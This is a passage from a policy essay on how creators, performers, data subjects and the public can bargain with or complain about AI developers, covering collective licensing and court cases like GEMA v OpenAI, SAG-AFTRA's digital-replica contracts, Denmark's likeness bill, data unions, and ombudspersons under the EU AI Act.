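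In the United Kingdom, the Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA) planned to launch a training licence for books, journals and magazines in the third quarter of 2025. CLA said the licence would cover training, fine-tuning and retrieval, in which a chatbot looks up a text to answer a question. Copyright Agency (2026), CLA's Australian counterpart, reported in March 2026 that the first stage had only just opened, with publishers invited to opt in. Neither organisation named a developer that had signed up.

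CLA has got further with workplace licences, which let staff at a licensed business copy published material into the prompts they give an AI tool. In 2026, CLA and Copyright Agency agreed that each could include the other's works in such licences, the first AI-related agreement between members of their international federation (CLA, 2026). The Copyright Clearance Center (CCC) in the United States also includes some AI rights in its annual licence for businesses. It sells a separate licence for training AI systems, but has announced no major model developer as a customer for it.

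Workplace licences bring in money but give authors no leverage over developers. If an employee of a drug company pastes a journal article into a chatbot, the company pays for the licence and the journal's publisher gets a share. The chatbot's developer isn't a party to the licence and doesn't have to change anything.

Developers pay for training data mostly through direct deals with large copyright owners. Kluwer Copyright Blog cites a British Film Institute count of more than 79 such agreements between March 2023 and February 2025. It also quotes a 2025 survey by the Council of the EU, which found that training licences from collective management organisations remained "rare in the EU".

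### Why GEMA went to court

On purely financial grounds, a developer should pay no more to license a society's songs than the value its product would lose without them. It should also pay no more than the expected cost of using them without a licence, which is its chance of losing in court multiplied by what losing would cost. If the songs are worth €20 million to the developer and it has a one in four chance of losing €40 million in court, the most it should pay is €10 million. If the law lets it train on the songs for free, it should pay nothing.

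Refusing to license works for AI training is much more effective when rightsholders do it together. A music generator hardly needs any one German song, but it would be noticeably worse if it were trained without any German songs, so a society that controls nearly all of a country's songs can ask for more than its members could get separately. A new scheme that starts with only a few publishers' books doesn't have this advantage.

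GEMA sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, which ChatGPT had reproduced in large part when asked. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court held that OpenAI had infringed copyright both when its models memorised the lyrics and when ChatGPT repeated them to users. The EU's copyright exception for text and data mining allows companies to copy works to analyse them, but the court held that it didn't cover copies that remained in the model.

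The European Audiovisual Observatory (2026) reports that the court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics, both in its models and in their outputs, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. OpenAI also had to compensate GEMA and disclose how much it had used the lyrics and what it had earned from them. The disclosure gave GEMA the kind of information a developer would normally have to report under a licence, although only for nine lyrics.

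OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the Swiss law firm MME (2026). Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the appeal as pending before the Munich Higher Regional Court, so the judgment isn't final.

The Munich court's order against OpenAI could be hard to comply with where a model is already finished. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* suggests that a developer might filter outputs, buy licences or retrain future versions. A filter would be cheapest and would stop ChatGPT from repeating the song lyrics at issue, but the lyrics would still be stored in the model, and the order covers that storage too.

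GEMA won again in the same court on 31 July 2026, this time against Suno, an American company that generates music. The case concerned six songs. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court also found Suno's training in the United States unlawful, after discussing the American fair use doctrine for thirty pages. Suno had taken the songs from YouTube by getting around its download restrictions. Colliander's *Tysk dom mot AI-musik kan få globala konsekvenser* (2026) adds that Suno must account for its revenue and pay damages that the court hasn't yet set.

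GEMA has limited power to refuse licenses. German law generally requires collecting societies to license the rights they manage to anyone on reasonable terms, and a company that disputes the price can pay the disputed part into escrow and start using the works. GEMA can therefore use its court victories to get a better price, but a songwriter who wants no AI company to use her work at any price has to withhold those rights from GEMA.

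### An opinion that could lower the price

On 3 November 2026, the EU's Court of Justice received advice much less favourable to rightsholders from Maciej Szpunar, an advocate general, whose job is to recommend how the Court should rule. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, had sued Google over its Gemini chatbot, and the Hungarian court had asked whether EU law allows developers to train on press articles. The Court's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) summarises Szpunar's view that developers can generally train on protected works for free under the text and data mining exception.

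The Court doesn't have to follow Advocate General Szpunar. He also recommended that it leave the training questions unanswered because nothing showed that Google had trained on Like Company's articles. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he said that some of his views on these hypothetical questions were provisional. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Reflections on AG Szpunar's Opinion in Like Company* (2026) notes that two more cases on generative AI and copyright are already before the Court.

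If the Court eventually agreed with him, rightsholders could still opt out of the exception. But opting out works badly. Kluwer Copyright Blog's series on collective licensing points out that there is no standard format, that many web crawlers seem to ignore the signals, and that courts in Germany, the Netherlands and Hungary disagree about what counts as a valid opt-out. If an author gets the format wrong, developers can use her work for free and have no need to buy a licence from her.

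Szpunar was stricter about chatbots that fetch news articles to answer questions. He thought a chatbot's provider could infringe a publisher's rights if it bypassed a paywall, or if the chatbot's answer reused so much of the article's wording that readers no longer needed the original. In his opinion, this left publishers in "a strong bargaining position".

Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, argues that publishers have little power to bargain with Google. Google uses the same bots for Gemini and for its search engine, so a publisher that blocks them may disappear from search results and lose most of its readers. Gemini can then get the news from another publisher. Schrepel's argument is strongest when one publisher faces Google alone. If all the publishers in a country refused together, Gemini would struggle to answer questions about local news,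 but each publisher would be tempted to give in first to keep its search traffic.

### The Parliament's resolution

An author can't sue a developer until she can show that it used her work, and the developer holds the records. On 10 March 2026 the European Parliament adopted a resolution, by 460 votes to 71 with 88 abstentions, that asked the European Commission to change this. The European Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a rebuttable presumption under which courts would assume that a developer that hadn't met its transparency duties had used the work, unless it proved otherwise. A developer that lost would also pay reasonable legal costs.

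This is worded as a presumption of use, although people often call it a presumption of infringement. A developer could still argue that its use was legal under the text and data mining exception, and on Szpunar's reading it would often win. The presumption would help authors most where they had validly opted out or the developer had used a pirated copy. Even then, much would depend on what developers had to disclose. The *Report on copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), which the European Parliament's legal affairs committee prepared for the vote, called for a list of every protected work used in training.

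Members of the Parliament also asked the Commission to help set up voluntary collective licences in each sector, open to individual creators, and to respect the wishes of anyone who refuses. They wanted the Commission to look for a way to pay for past uses, but opposed letting developers buy a global training licence for a flat fee.

The resolution isn't binding, and so far the Commission has only gathered opinions. After a call for evidence earlier in the year, it held a consultation from 29 September to 3 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *La Commission sollicite un retour d'information sur les défis*. Two weeks later, Euronews' *Germany and 10 other EU countries urge new copyright rules* (2026) reported that eleven governments were pressing the Commission to propose a law.

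### The case against collective licences

The Kluwer Copyright Blog argues that each type of licence has a serious flaw. Voluntary licences cover only people who know about them and have time to join, which often excludes small creators. Developers also remain open to claims from everyone who didn't join. The blog prefers a digital system where developers could find and buy permissions automatically, much as online advertising systems handle billions of small transactions a day. This would make licences cheaper to buy, but advertisers use those systems because they can't get the space for free, and developers that think they can train for free would have little reason to use one.

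A national extended licence would cover more people, but only in one country, whereas developers train on works from everywhere. It would also apply only to authors who had opted out of the text and data mining exception, because developers need no licence for works whose owners haven't. Those authors would have to opt out again to stay out of the licence. An EU-wide law could solve both problems, but only if the EU also changed the exception.

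Spain's draft also gave developers ten working days to stop using a work after its owner opted out, but failed to explain how they could do this with a model already on the market.

Statutory licences could cover everybody, but they may conflict with the Berne Convention, the main international treaty on copyright. Under its "three-step test", an exception must be limited to certain special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work, and must not unreasonably harm the owner's legitimate interests. According to the blog, a licence narrow enough to pass the test would leave developers at risk when a model repeats a text it has memorised, and one broad enough to cover that might fail.

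One reasonable reply is that exceptions for private copying also cover enormous numbers of works and have survived. Another comes from the copyright scholar Martin Senftleben, whom the blog cites. He argues that adequate payment can prevent unreasonable harm to authors, at least if they can still opt out, but warns that charging developers before they have earned anything could hold back innovation.

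Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) proposes a levy that avoids the upfront cost. Companies that sell access to AI models in the EU would pay a percentage of that revenue into a single fund, wherever they trained the models. Most of the money would go to creators and other rightsholders, with a guaranteed share for authors and performers. The rest would go to libraries, archives and similar institutions. In return, developers could train on anything publicly available, even if its owner had opted out. Authors could still refuse by putting their work behind a paywall.

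The levy would reach many people whom licences probably won't, and it wouldn't require a court to decide whether training is legal. But a poet who publishes online to find readers would have to either lose most of them or let every developer train on her poems. Open Future consulted the AI developers Mistral and Black Forest Labs, and Mistral had already called for a European content levy. Developers have reason to like the idea, since a predictable charge would replace the risk that someone refuses permission. Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026) also supports a levy, but would use it for a general fund without giving individual creators a right to payment.

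### Do licences affect how developers build models?

A developer that refuses to buy a voluntary licence and respects opt-outs has to train on other data. If it buys the licence, the effect on its data sourcing depends on the licence's terms.

GEMA's terms mostly set a price. As GEMA describes it, the 30% rate doesn't depend on how many songs a developer trains on, so a developer that has paid has no financial reason to use fewer. The terms also don't require the developer to test its model differently or delay a release.

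STIM asks more of the developer, which must have an outside company analyse its output, define the allowed uses of generated music in its terms of service and prohibit the rest. The basic licence doesn't let the developer sublicense the music for large advertising campaigns, television, radio or film. CISAC's *STIM launches world's first collective AI music licence* says that the analysis makes revenues auditable in real time. This audit covers money and musical influence, so it wouldn't necessarily reveal an unlicensed song in the training data. The terms still affect what Songfox can offer its customers, and Songfox accepted them in return for a legal supply of music. A large developer with a model already on the market would be harder to persuade.

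Licences that must be renewed could give licensors more power. Withdrawing a work does not change a model that has already been trained, but developers train new ones regularly. If each licence covered only one version of a model, the licensing organisation could ask for changes before licensing the next, provided its members were willing to lose the income if the developer refused.

The members who decide this may not be typical. EU rules allow countries to let collective management organisations restrict members' voting rights according to their earnings. At GEMA, members who have earned enough over several years can vote in person at the general assembly, while the others elect delegates. Giving more weight to people with more at stake is reasonable, but a publisher with a large catalogue may welcome a new source of income that a songwriter sees as payment for training her replacement.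 If a publisher has 10,000 songs in STIM's licence and a songwriter has ten, splitting the training money equally per work gives the publisher a thousand times as much.

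## Collective bargaining over voices, likenesses and personal data

Collecting societies can license songs because songwriters own them, but an actor doesn't own her voice in the same way. Copyright protects recordings of it, which usually belong to a studio, so she may have nothing to license to a company that imitates her. American actors got around this by bargaining as workers, since they could withhold their labour.

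### What a strike can buy

In July 2023, SAG-AFTRA, the union for about 160,000 American screen actors and other performers, went on strike against the film and television studios. AI was one of the main issues. The union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, said the studios wanted to scan background actors, pay them for one day and use the scans forever. The studios denied this and said they would use a scan only in the production that had hired the actor. The strike lasted 118 days, and the writers were also on strike for most of that time, so the studios could make very little.

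The contract that ended the strike sets terms for digital replicas, which are computer-made copies of a performer's voice or appearance. A studio that wants to make a replica of an actor it has hired must tell her how it will use the replica, get her consent and pay her for the hours the scan takes. If the replica appears in scenes she would otherwise have acted, the studio pays her for the days those scenes would have taken. The studio must get her consent again and agree a new fee with her to use the replica in another production. It also needs her consent to build a replica from old footage without hiring her.

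Suppose an actor would have worked five days on a set of scenes at $1,200 a day. The studio owes her $6,000 whether she performs the scenes or it uses her digital replica, so the replica saves it nothing on her wages. Consent alone would protect her less, since an unknown actor who refuses a scan can lose the part to someone who agrees to one.

Video game performers were on strike from July 2024 to June 2025. Their new contract lets them suspend their consent for companies to make new material with their digital replicas during a strike. Without that clause, a company could have continued making new material with the replicas throughout a strike.

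Consent rules don't protect performers against an invented actor who resembles nobody. In 2025, the makers of Tilly Norwood, a computer-generated "actress", promoted her to talent agents. SAG-AFTRA objected that the software behind her was trained on the work of countless performers without permission, but no single performer could show that Norwood was a copy of them.

According to *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger*, the union's 2026 contract with the studios allows producers to use AI performers only if these performers bring "significant additional value" compared with a live actor or that actor's digital replica. The union expects this wording, together with an arbitration provision, to limit AI performers to a handful of unusual cases. Whether it does will depend on how arbitrators interpret "significant", since a studio could argue that an AI performer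 adds value to a long series because it never ages or gets tired.

The union got these terms without another strike, and Dalton's *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (2026) reported that a walkout never seemed likely. The studios wanted a four-year contract instead of the usual three, and SAG-AFTRA's *Summer 2026* (2026) explains that the union agreed only after the studios made the extra year worthwhile for members. The 2023 strike probably made a fourth year without a strike more valuable to the studios. But four years is a long time to keep the same AI rules when the technology changes so quickly.

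About 91% of the members who voted approved the contract, but turnout was 19%, so fewer than one in five eligible members voted for it. That is a weak mandate, though the authors in the Anthropic class action had no vote on their settlement.

### Who could object to Sora

The union's contract binds studios because they employ actors. OpenAI had no such contract with the performers whose faces appeared in Sora 2, the video app it released to invited users on 30 September 2025. OpenAI's policy already required living people to opt in before anyone could copy their voice or likeness, but users still generated the likeness of Bryan Cranston, the star of *Breaking Bad*.

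TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails* reports that Cranston went to his union. On 20 October, he and the union issued a joint statement with OpenAI, two large talent agencies and the agents' trade association (SAG-AFTRA, 2025). In it, OpenAI expressed regret and said it had strengthened its safeguards. So for living people, OpenAI mainly changed how well it enforced its rule.

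OpenAI changed its rule for dead public figures after Sora users made videos of Martin Luther King Jr. and his daughter Bernice King complained. Gutierrez (2025) reported that OpenAI paused depictions of him and promised stronger guardrails for historical figures. OpenAI also said that the representatives or estates of other recently deceased public figures could ask it to block their likenesses. This opt-out protected only people with a representative who knew about Sora and made the request.

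OpenAI acted on the objections to Sora within three weeks of its launch, while Arve Hjalmar Holmen's complaint about ChatGPT's false murder story was still pending after 20 months. The people who objected to Sora didn't need a formal right to be consulted, because they could attract press coverage and afford to sue, and their agents represented many of the actors and directors OpenAI might want as partners.

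NPR (2025) described the opt-in policy as covering all "artists, performers, and individuals", so unknown people formally had the same protection as Cranston. How much the policy helps them depends on how a company enforces it. If the software rejects every real face unless its owner has consented, Cranston's complaint also protects people who have never heard of SAG-AFTRA, but if the company mostly blocks a list of famous names, the complaint mainly protects the people on that list. Unknown people are also less likely to find out about a fake of themselves, because they don't have millions of people who can recognise them and report it, as Cranston does.

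### A right to one's own face

Lawmakers have started to give everyone some of the control that Cranston's fame gave him. Denmark's culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced a bill on 8 October 2026 to ban people from sharing realistic digital imitations of others without their consent. She told reporters that someone had turned a photograph from her profile into a video of her appearing to speak. B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026) reports that she hoped the law would take effect at the new year. The bill still needed parliament's approval, and its planned start date had already slipped from 31 March 2026 in the Ministry of Culture's first draft to 1 July in a later one.

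In April 2025, members of both parties in the US Congress reintroduced the NO FAKES bill, which would create a national right over digital replicas where there is now a patchwork of state laws. The table compares the 2025 NO FAKES text with the later Danish draft, the *Draft act amending the Copyright Act*, which has the same central rules as the October bill.

| | Danish draft | NO FAKES bill (2025) |
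|---|---|---|
| Who holds the right | Everyone, including foreigners, until 50 years after death | Everyone, with limited rights for heirs |
| What it forbids | Making a realistic imitation public without consent | Publishing a replica without consent, or selling a tool designed mainly to make unauthorised replicas of particular people |
| How people enforce it | Notices to platforms and civil claims, with no criminal penalty | Notices to platforms and lawsuits, with minimum damages |
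| Who may enforce it for many people | Anyone may notify a platform, but no body gets a general right to sue or license for everyone | Record companies may sue for artists under exclusive contract, but no body may sue for the public |

Satire stays legal in Denmark unless it is misinformation that puts other people in serious danger, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026). Stampe expects the courts to have difficulty making that distinction.

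Both proposals restrict publication more than development. In Denmark, a developer could still offer a tool that copies faces, and a person could use it at a private party. The law would mostly apply to the social network where somebody posted the result. It would apply directly to a developer only if the developer also published what its users made, as in the video feed of OpenAI's Sora. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) adds that platforms would remove the imitations only within Denmark, so people elsewhere could still see them.

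The Danish proposal would create one right for performers, over imitations of their performances, and another for everybody, over imitations of their physical characteristics. Performers' organisations could license the performers' right collectively, including through extended licences. The ministry excluded the general right from extended licences because personal characteristics are so closely tied to who someone is.

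This partly answers a criticism from the copyright scholar Bernt Hugenholtz. A written question in the Danish parliament, published in Folketinget's *Kulturudvalget (KUU) Alm. del*, asked the minister to respond to his argument that Denmark had chosen the wrong legal framework, since copyright traditionally encourages people to share and exploit creative work in return for payment. Under the draft, no society could sell the use of a stranger's face, and people who had agreed to an imitation could withdraw their consent for future publication. But they would have nobody to negotiate for them unless they organised it themselves.

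### Selling data together

In *A Blueprint for a Better Digital Society* (2018), the computer scientist Jaron Lanier and the economist Glen Weyl proposed an organisation called a "mediator of individual data". People would join one much as workers join a union, and it would negotiate royalties or wages with companies that use their data. It would have a legal (fiduciary) duty to put its members' interests first. Members unhappy with its terms could move to a competitor.

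A data union usually pools its members' data so that they can sell it or withhold it together. Data trusts put more weight on the trustees' duty of loyalty to members. In *Bottom-up Data Trusts* (2019), Sylvie Delacroix and Neil Lawrence suggested that people could hand control of their data rights to trustees and choose between trusts with different aims. One trust might release health records only for medical research, while another might try to earn as much as possible.

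The EU's Data Governance Act, which has applied since September 2023, requires such data intermediaries to register with a national authority and bars them from using the data for their own purposes. An intermediary that serves individuals must act in their best interests. The Act also recognises data cooperatives, which can negotiate terms for their members. But members can't sign away their rights under the GDPR, so a cooperative can't promise a developer that nobody will later withdraw consent. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed making registration voluntary.

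In the United States, competition law is another obstacle. Unions can agree on wages because antitrust law exempts them, but a thousand independent people who agree on a minimum price for their data may be fixing prices. The exemption covers labour, and posting personal photographs does not clearly count as labour, although it would be odd if the Sherman Act stopped people from bargaining collectively with a company worth a trillion dollars.

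SAG-AFTRA also provides the clearest examples of deals between an organised group and AI developers. In 2024 it reached agreements with several small voice companies, including Ethovox, which planned to train a general voice model on recordings from consenting actors. The actors would get a fee for the recording session and a share of revenue for as long as the model was in use. The Ethovox deal covers training itself, whereas the studio contract mainly covers replicas.

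Ordinary people have gained less from collective bargaining. In April 2025 Wired reported that Vana, a start-up that lets people pool their data, had supplied material for Collective-1, a language model built with another start-up, Flower AI. The model was small by the standards of the time. No leading developer has been widely reported to have paid a data union or trust for training data. Developers buy people's posts from the platforms that host them. Google's 2024 deal with Reddit was reportedly worth $60 million a year, and the people who wrote the posts had no part in the negotiations.

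Vana's data also included private messages from X, Reddit and Telegram. A private message involves at least two people, but only one of them has to join Vana for the message to be included.

### When other people sell

The legal scholar Salomé Viljoen argues in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021) that most privacy law deals with the relationship between a company and the person who gives it data, which she calls vertical. But companies value data largely because it tells them about other people who have something in common with that person. She calls the relationships among these people horizontal. A contract between a company and one person can't settle what the company may learn about everybody else.

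Genetic data shows most clearly how one person's data can identify another. In 2018, police in California identified Joseph DeAngelo as the Golden State Killer through distant relatives whose DNA was on genealogy websites. Yaniv Erlich and colleagues estimated the same year that a database covering only 2% of a population could provide a third-cousin match for nearly anyone in that population. The same method can identify people who have done nothing wrong.

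The effect on prices is just as bad for people who refuse to sell their data. Suppose a company wants to use typing patterns to predict which of a town's 1,000 residents are depressed, and it can train an accurate model on data from any 50 of them. Each resident it can make this prediction about is worth €20 to the company. The company's knowing this would be a loss of €50 each for 950 residents, but the other 50 don't mind.

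The company pays those 50 residents €5 each, or €250 in total, and earns €20,000 because the model now works on the whole town. The other 950 residents receive no payment and lose a total of €47,500.

The company then offers each resident €2 for her own typing data, which would slightly improve its prediction about her. The improvement is worth €3 to the company and costs her only another €1 of privacy, since the company can already make a good guess, so she accepts. She has lost €51 of privacy and received €2, but accepting was sensible because refusing would not have recovered the first €50. Anybody who looked only at the sale would conclude that she values her privacy at €2 or less.

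Daron Acemoglu and colleagues worked out in *Too Much Data* (2022) that when one person's data reveals information about others, each sale lowers the price the others can get for theirs. As a result, people may share far more than is good for them as a group. Paying people for their data doesn't fix this, because the price leaves out the harm to everyone else.

A voluntary data union does little better. If a company needs data from any *k* people out of *n*, the union can stop it only by signing up more than *n* − *k* of them. In the town, that means at least 951 of the 1,000 residents. A union trying to prevent genetic identification would need to sign up about 98% of the population, by Erlich's estimate, including the people who most enjoy genealogy.

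Refusing consent protects a performer from having her voice copied, but a studio can still replace her with a cheaper synthetic voice that isn't any particular person's. This is true even if the voice model learned only from performers who agreed and were paid.

### Bargaining for people who did not sign

The obvious solution is to give one organisation a mandate to bargain for the entire group. In the town, it could reject the company's offer on everyone's behalf, because €20,000 doesn't cover a loss of €47,500. If accurate predictions were worth €100 per person instead, the company would earn €100,000. The organisation could then ask for €60 per resident, leaving everybody better off and the company with €40,000.

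Under American labour law, a union chosen by most workers in a bargaining unit negotiates for all of them, including those who voted against it, and an employer can't avoid the agreement by offering individuals worse terms. This is why the clause on AI performers is more useful to actors than another consent form would have been. It restricts what studios do regardless of who supplied the training data, so a few performers can't undo the protection by selling their data.

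For data, the mandate would have to stop individuals from making their own deals, because an extended licence with an opt-out would fail if the 50 willing residents could opt out and sell separately. Under such a mandate, those residents would each lose €5 and some freedom over their own data. That loss matters, particularly if one of them is a patient who wants researchers to have the data. A majority also can't waive a dissenter's rights under the EU's GDPR, so the organisation could safely refuse on everyone's behalf but not consent.

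The majority's interests may also conflict with the minority's. In a group of 1,000 residents, the 900 who have never been depressed might accept €60 each for a model that employers will use against the other 100. An actors' union faces similar conflicts between famous actors and extras, but its members know one another's jobs and can vote out their leaders.

The affected group is also much harder to define than a studio's workforce, which is listed on a payroll. A model that infers depression from typing affects anyone who types in a country where the company sells it, and most of them will never learn that data from 50 strangers made it possible. Viljoen concludes that such decisions need democratic public institutions, because private contracts cannot include everyone the data describes. An organisation that could stop non-members from selling their data would need powers that normally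 only a legislature can give.

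## Ombudspersons and public advocates

Legislatures already pay some officials to represent people who never joined an organisation or signed a mandate. The best known is the ombudsperson, who investigates complaints independently and usually issues recommendations, not orders. Sweden's parliament created the office in 1809 to check on judges and civil servants, and more than a hundred countries now have a similar office.

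### From complaint to recommendation

The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, investigates the EU's own institutions, and her procedure is typical. Any EU citizen or resident can complain free of charge and without a lawyer, even about a problem that didn't affect them personally. They must first raise the matter with the institution, then complain to the Ombudsman within two years of learning the facts. The complaint must be about maladministration, which covers breaking the law but can also include ignoring letters or giving no reasons for a decision.

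If the complaint falls within her mandate and looks worth pursuing, Anjinho opens an inquiry. In a 2025 letter about one complaint, she sent the European Commission questions to answer in writing and a list of documents to provide. She planned to publish the reply, but promised not to show confidential documents to anyone without the Commission's agreement. Complainants therefore get a representative who can read files they can't, though they have to trust her account of what is in them.

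Many cases end when the institution accepts a solution proposed by the European Ombudsman. If it refuses, she can issue a formal recommendation, and the institution has three months to respond. After that she can publish a finding of maladministration and, in important cases, report to the European Parliament, whose members can question the Commission about it. She can't overturn a decision, impose a fine or order compensation.

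The European Ombudsman's office handled 3,490 complaints in 2025, up 54% from 2,264 the year before, while its inquiries rose by 19% to 492. The European Ombudsman (2026) attributes part of the increase in complaints to AI tools, which suggest the office to people who want help with the EU administration. The office has no power to investigate some of these people's complaints. The Brussels Times' *European Ombudsman at a crossroads* explains that when a complaint is about how a member state applies EU law, the office refers it to that country's ombudsperson.

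### Why AI developers are outside the system

Parliaments created ombudspersons to watch over governments, partly because a citizen who dislikes the tax office can't switch to another one. Unlike most customers of a company, a guest recorded by Otter's note-taking tool can't switch either. But a public-sector ombudsperson would normally have to turn her complaint away because Otter is a private company.

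Some industries have their own ombudspersons. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, which financial firms fund, can order a bank to compensate a customer, and its decision binds the bank if the customer accepts it. But the service mostly takes complaints from customers, so a similar ombudsperson for AI would help a chatbot's subscribers but not the novelists whose books were used to train it.

A public-sector ombudsperson can investigate how public bodies use AI. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudsman makes suggestions to help ensure accountability in Commission's use of AI* urged the European Commission to train the staff who oversee its AI systems to question the results. It also suggested that the Commission consider consulting the public before adopting powerful new tools. In October 2026, Ombudswoman Anjinho asked the Commission to keep better records of how outside experts use AI when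 they evaluate projects for EU funding (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission to improve recording of AI use*, 2026). If an expert pastes an applicant's proposal into a chatbot, the applicant is affected by a system she didn't use, and without a record she might never find out. A complaint from her could lead the Commission to change its rules for experts, but it wouldn't require the chatbot's developer to do anything.

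### Influencing a developer through its regulator

The Commission also regulates the companies that develop general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate their models, restrict access to them and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). An ombudsperson who changes how the Commission uses these powers could affect every large developer at once.

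Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, filed a complaint of this kind in October 2025 about the Code of Practice, voluntary guidelines that help developers comply with the AI Act. The Act requires developers to keep up-to-date information on the energy their models consume, including during development. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*, reports Lagodinsky's argument that the Code violates the Act by exempting developers that lack the energy data. A developer might lack the data because it rents computers from a cloud company that doesn't share the figures.

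Lagodinsky had already asked the Commission to amend the Code, but the Commission replied that it could only decide whether the Code as a whole was adequate. Anjinho opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*). She asked the Commission to address the energy problem and to explain why it thought it couldn't assess individual parts of the Code (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*).

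On 8 October 2026, nearly a year after the complaint, the office announced the outcome in the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026). Anjinho closed the inquiry by encouraging the Commission to act, which doesn't oblige it to amend the Code or oblige developers to measure anything. Even if developers complied fully, people who live beside a data centre or share an electricity grid with one would still not see the figures, because the Act requires developers to give this documentation to regulators on request but not to publish it.

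Anjinho's inquiry into technical standards may have more effect. European standards organisations are turning the AI Act's broad requirements for high-risk systems into detailed instructions, and the law presumes that a company following the official standards meets those requirements. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that she asked the Commission on 27 November 2026 to make this work more transparent. If people can follow the drafting, they can object before companies build their testing and data practices around the standards, though they would still need the time and technical knowledge.

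Campaigners have also used the office to challenge the Commission's choice of advisers. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl accused consultancies hired to help draft the Code of having conflicts of interest. The European Ombudsman's *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations* (2026) concerns a similar accusation by four civil society organisations about the EU's special envoy for industrial AI. An ombudsperson can take these complaints because they concern how the Commission reaches its decisions, but is much less useful to someone who thinks the Commission followed the proper procedure and still let a dangerous model onto the market.

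### What the AI Act adds

Article 85 of the AI Act lets any person or organisation report a suspected breach to a market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces most of the Act. Complainants don't have to be users or to have suffered any harm. This is one of the few formal routes open to bystanders, but it is weak because the authority only has to take the complaint into account. By contrast, the GDPR requires a data protection authority to tell complainants what happened to their complaint, and they can go to court if it doesn't.

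Article 85 is also poorly suited to general-purpose models, because complaints under it go to national authorities, while the Commission supervises the developers of those models. Article 89 gives a right to complain about these developers, but only to companies that build their own products on the models. Anyone else can write to the Commission but has no formal right to complain.

Article 77 of the EU AI Act gives public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies and some ombudspersons, access to the documentation that the Act requires for high-risk AI systems. These include many systems used in hiring, education and policing. If the documents aren't enough to tell whether a system has violated people's rights, the body can ask the market surveillance authority to test it. The authority must then organise the test within a reasonable time and involve the body closely.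 These ombudspersons can therefore get information about private companies' products that they couldn't get under their ordinary powers. But in July 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems, so companies don't yet have to produce much of this documentation.

A draft Irish law would allow nine bodies, including Ireland's Ombudsman for Children's Office (OCO), to request documents about AI systems and to request testing. In *General Scheme of the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (2026), a submission to a parliamentary committee, the OCO welcomed the chance to request documents without waiting for a complaint, but was less confident that it could understand them. The files might describe a system's architecture and training data, so the office would need technically trained staff as well as lawyers to draft the requests. The draft law gave it no extra money and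 no access to the technical experts at Ireland's planned AI Office. The OCO warned that without such expertise it might not recognise what was significant in a document or be able to justify a request for testing.

The draft also did not clearly require regulators to tell the OCO about serious incidents. That omission could matter as much as the missing money, because the office can't request documents about a system it doesn't know about.

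Children need others to speak for them more than most people do. They can't vote, and they rarely sue or find the right regulator on their own. The OCO pointed out that the draft law mentioned children only in the office's title. It asked for assessments of the effects on children's rights before companies deploy AI products, and for children's rights experts on the AI Office's board. It also has a Youth Advisory Panel, whose members took their concerns about AI to a parliamentary committee in October 2025. By April 2026 the panel had been warning for almost two years about "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. Few representatives of non-users have such a regular way to learn the views of the people they represent.

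The OCO's proposal for a child-friendly complaints procedure covers only "children who are users of AI technologies". A girl whose classmates use an app to make a fake nude of her may never have used the app herself, but she needs the procedure at least as much as children who have.

### Proposals for an AI ombudsperson

Karine Gentelet argues in *Needed*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that AI regulation concentrates on the harms officials expect and has no early warning system for the ones people experience. She suggests giving existing offices, such as Canada's privacy commissioner, a stronger mandate to audit AI in the public sector. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, proposed in 2023 that the government consider a dedicated AI ombudsman to support people affected by AI and resolve disputes.

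New York City has a more detailed proposal. NYC Council's *Establishing an office of artificial intelligence oversight* (2026), also known as Introduction 919, would create this office within the city's consumer protection department. The office would run an online portal for complaints, warn the public about harmful uses of AI and recommend new rules. It could also recommend that the department or the city's lawyers take enforcement action. Council member Julie Won introduced the bill on 20 May 2026, and it was still in committee in June.

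The office would be closer to enforcement than a classic ombudsperson but less independent, because the department head would appoint its director and could reject the director's advice. It would handle only complaints that someone had used AI in violation of consumer protection law. If a man bought a fake investment after hearing a celebrity's cloned voice, he would clearly be a consumer, but the celebrity might have to complain elsewhere because she bought nothing.

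### Utility advocates and the cost of data centres

American states have given electricity customers a representative with more power. A monopoly utility usually needs permission from a state commission to raise its prices, and the commission decides after a hearing much like a trial. A household facing a $5 monthly increase won't hire an economist to contest it. Most states therefore have a consumer advocate, a public office with its own lawyers and experts, which can join the case as a party. It can demand the utility's internal figures, cross-examine its witnesses, negotiate a settlement and appeal to a court. Utility customers often pay for the advocate through a small charge on their bills.

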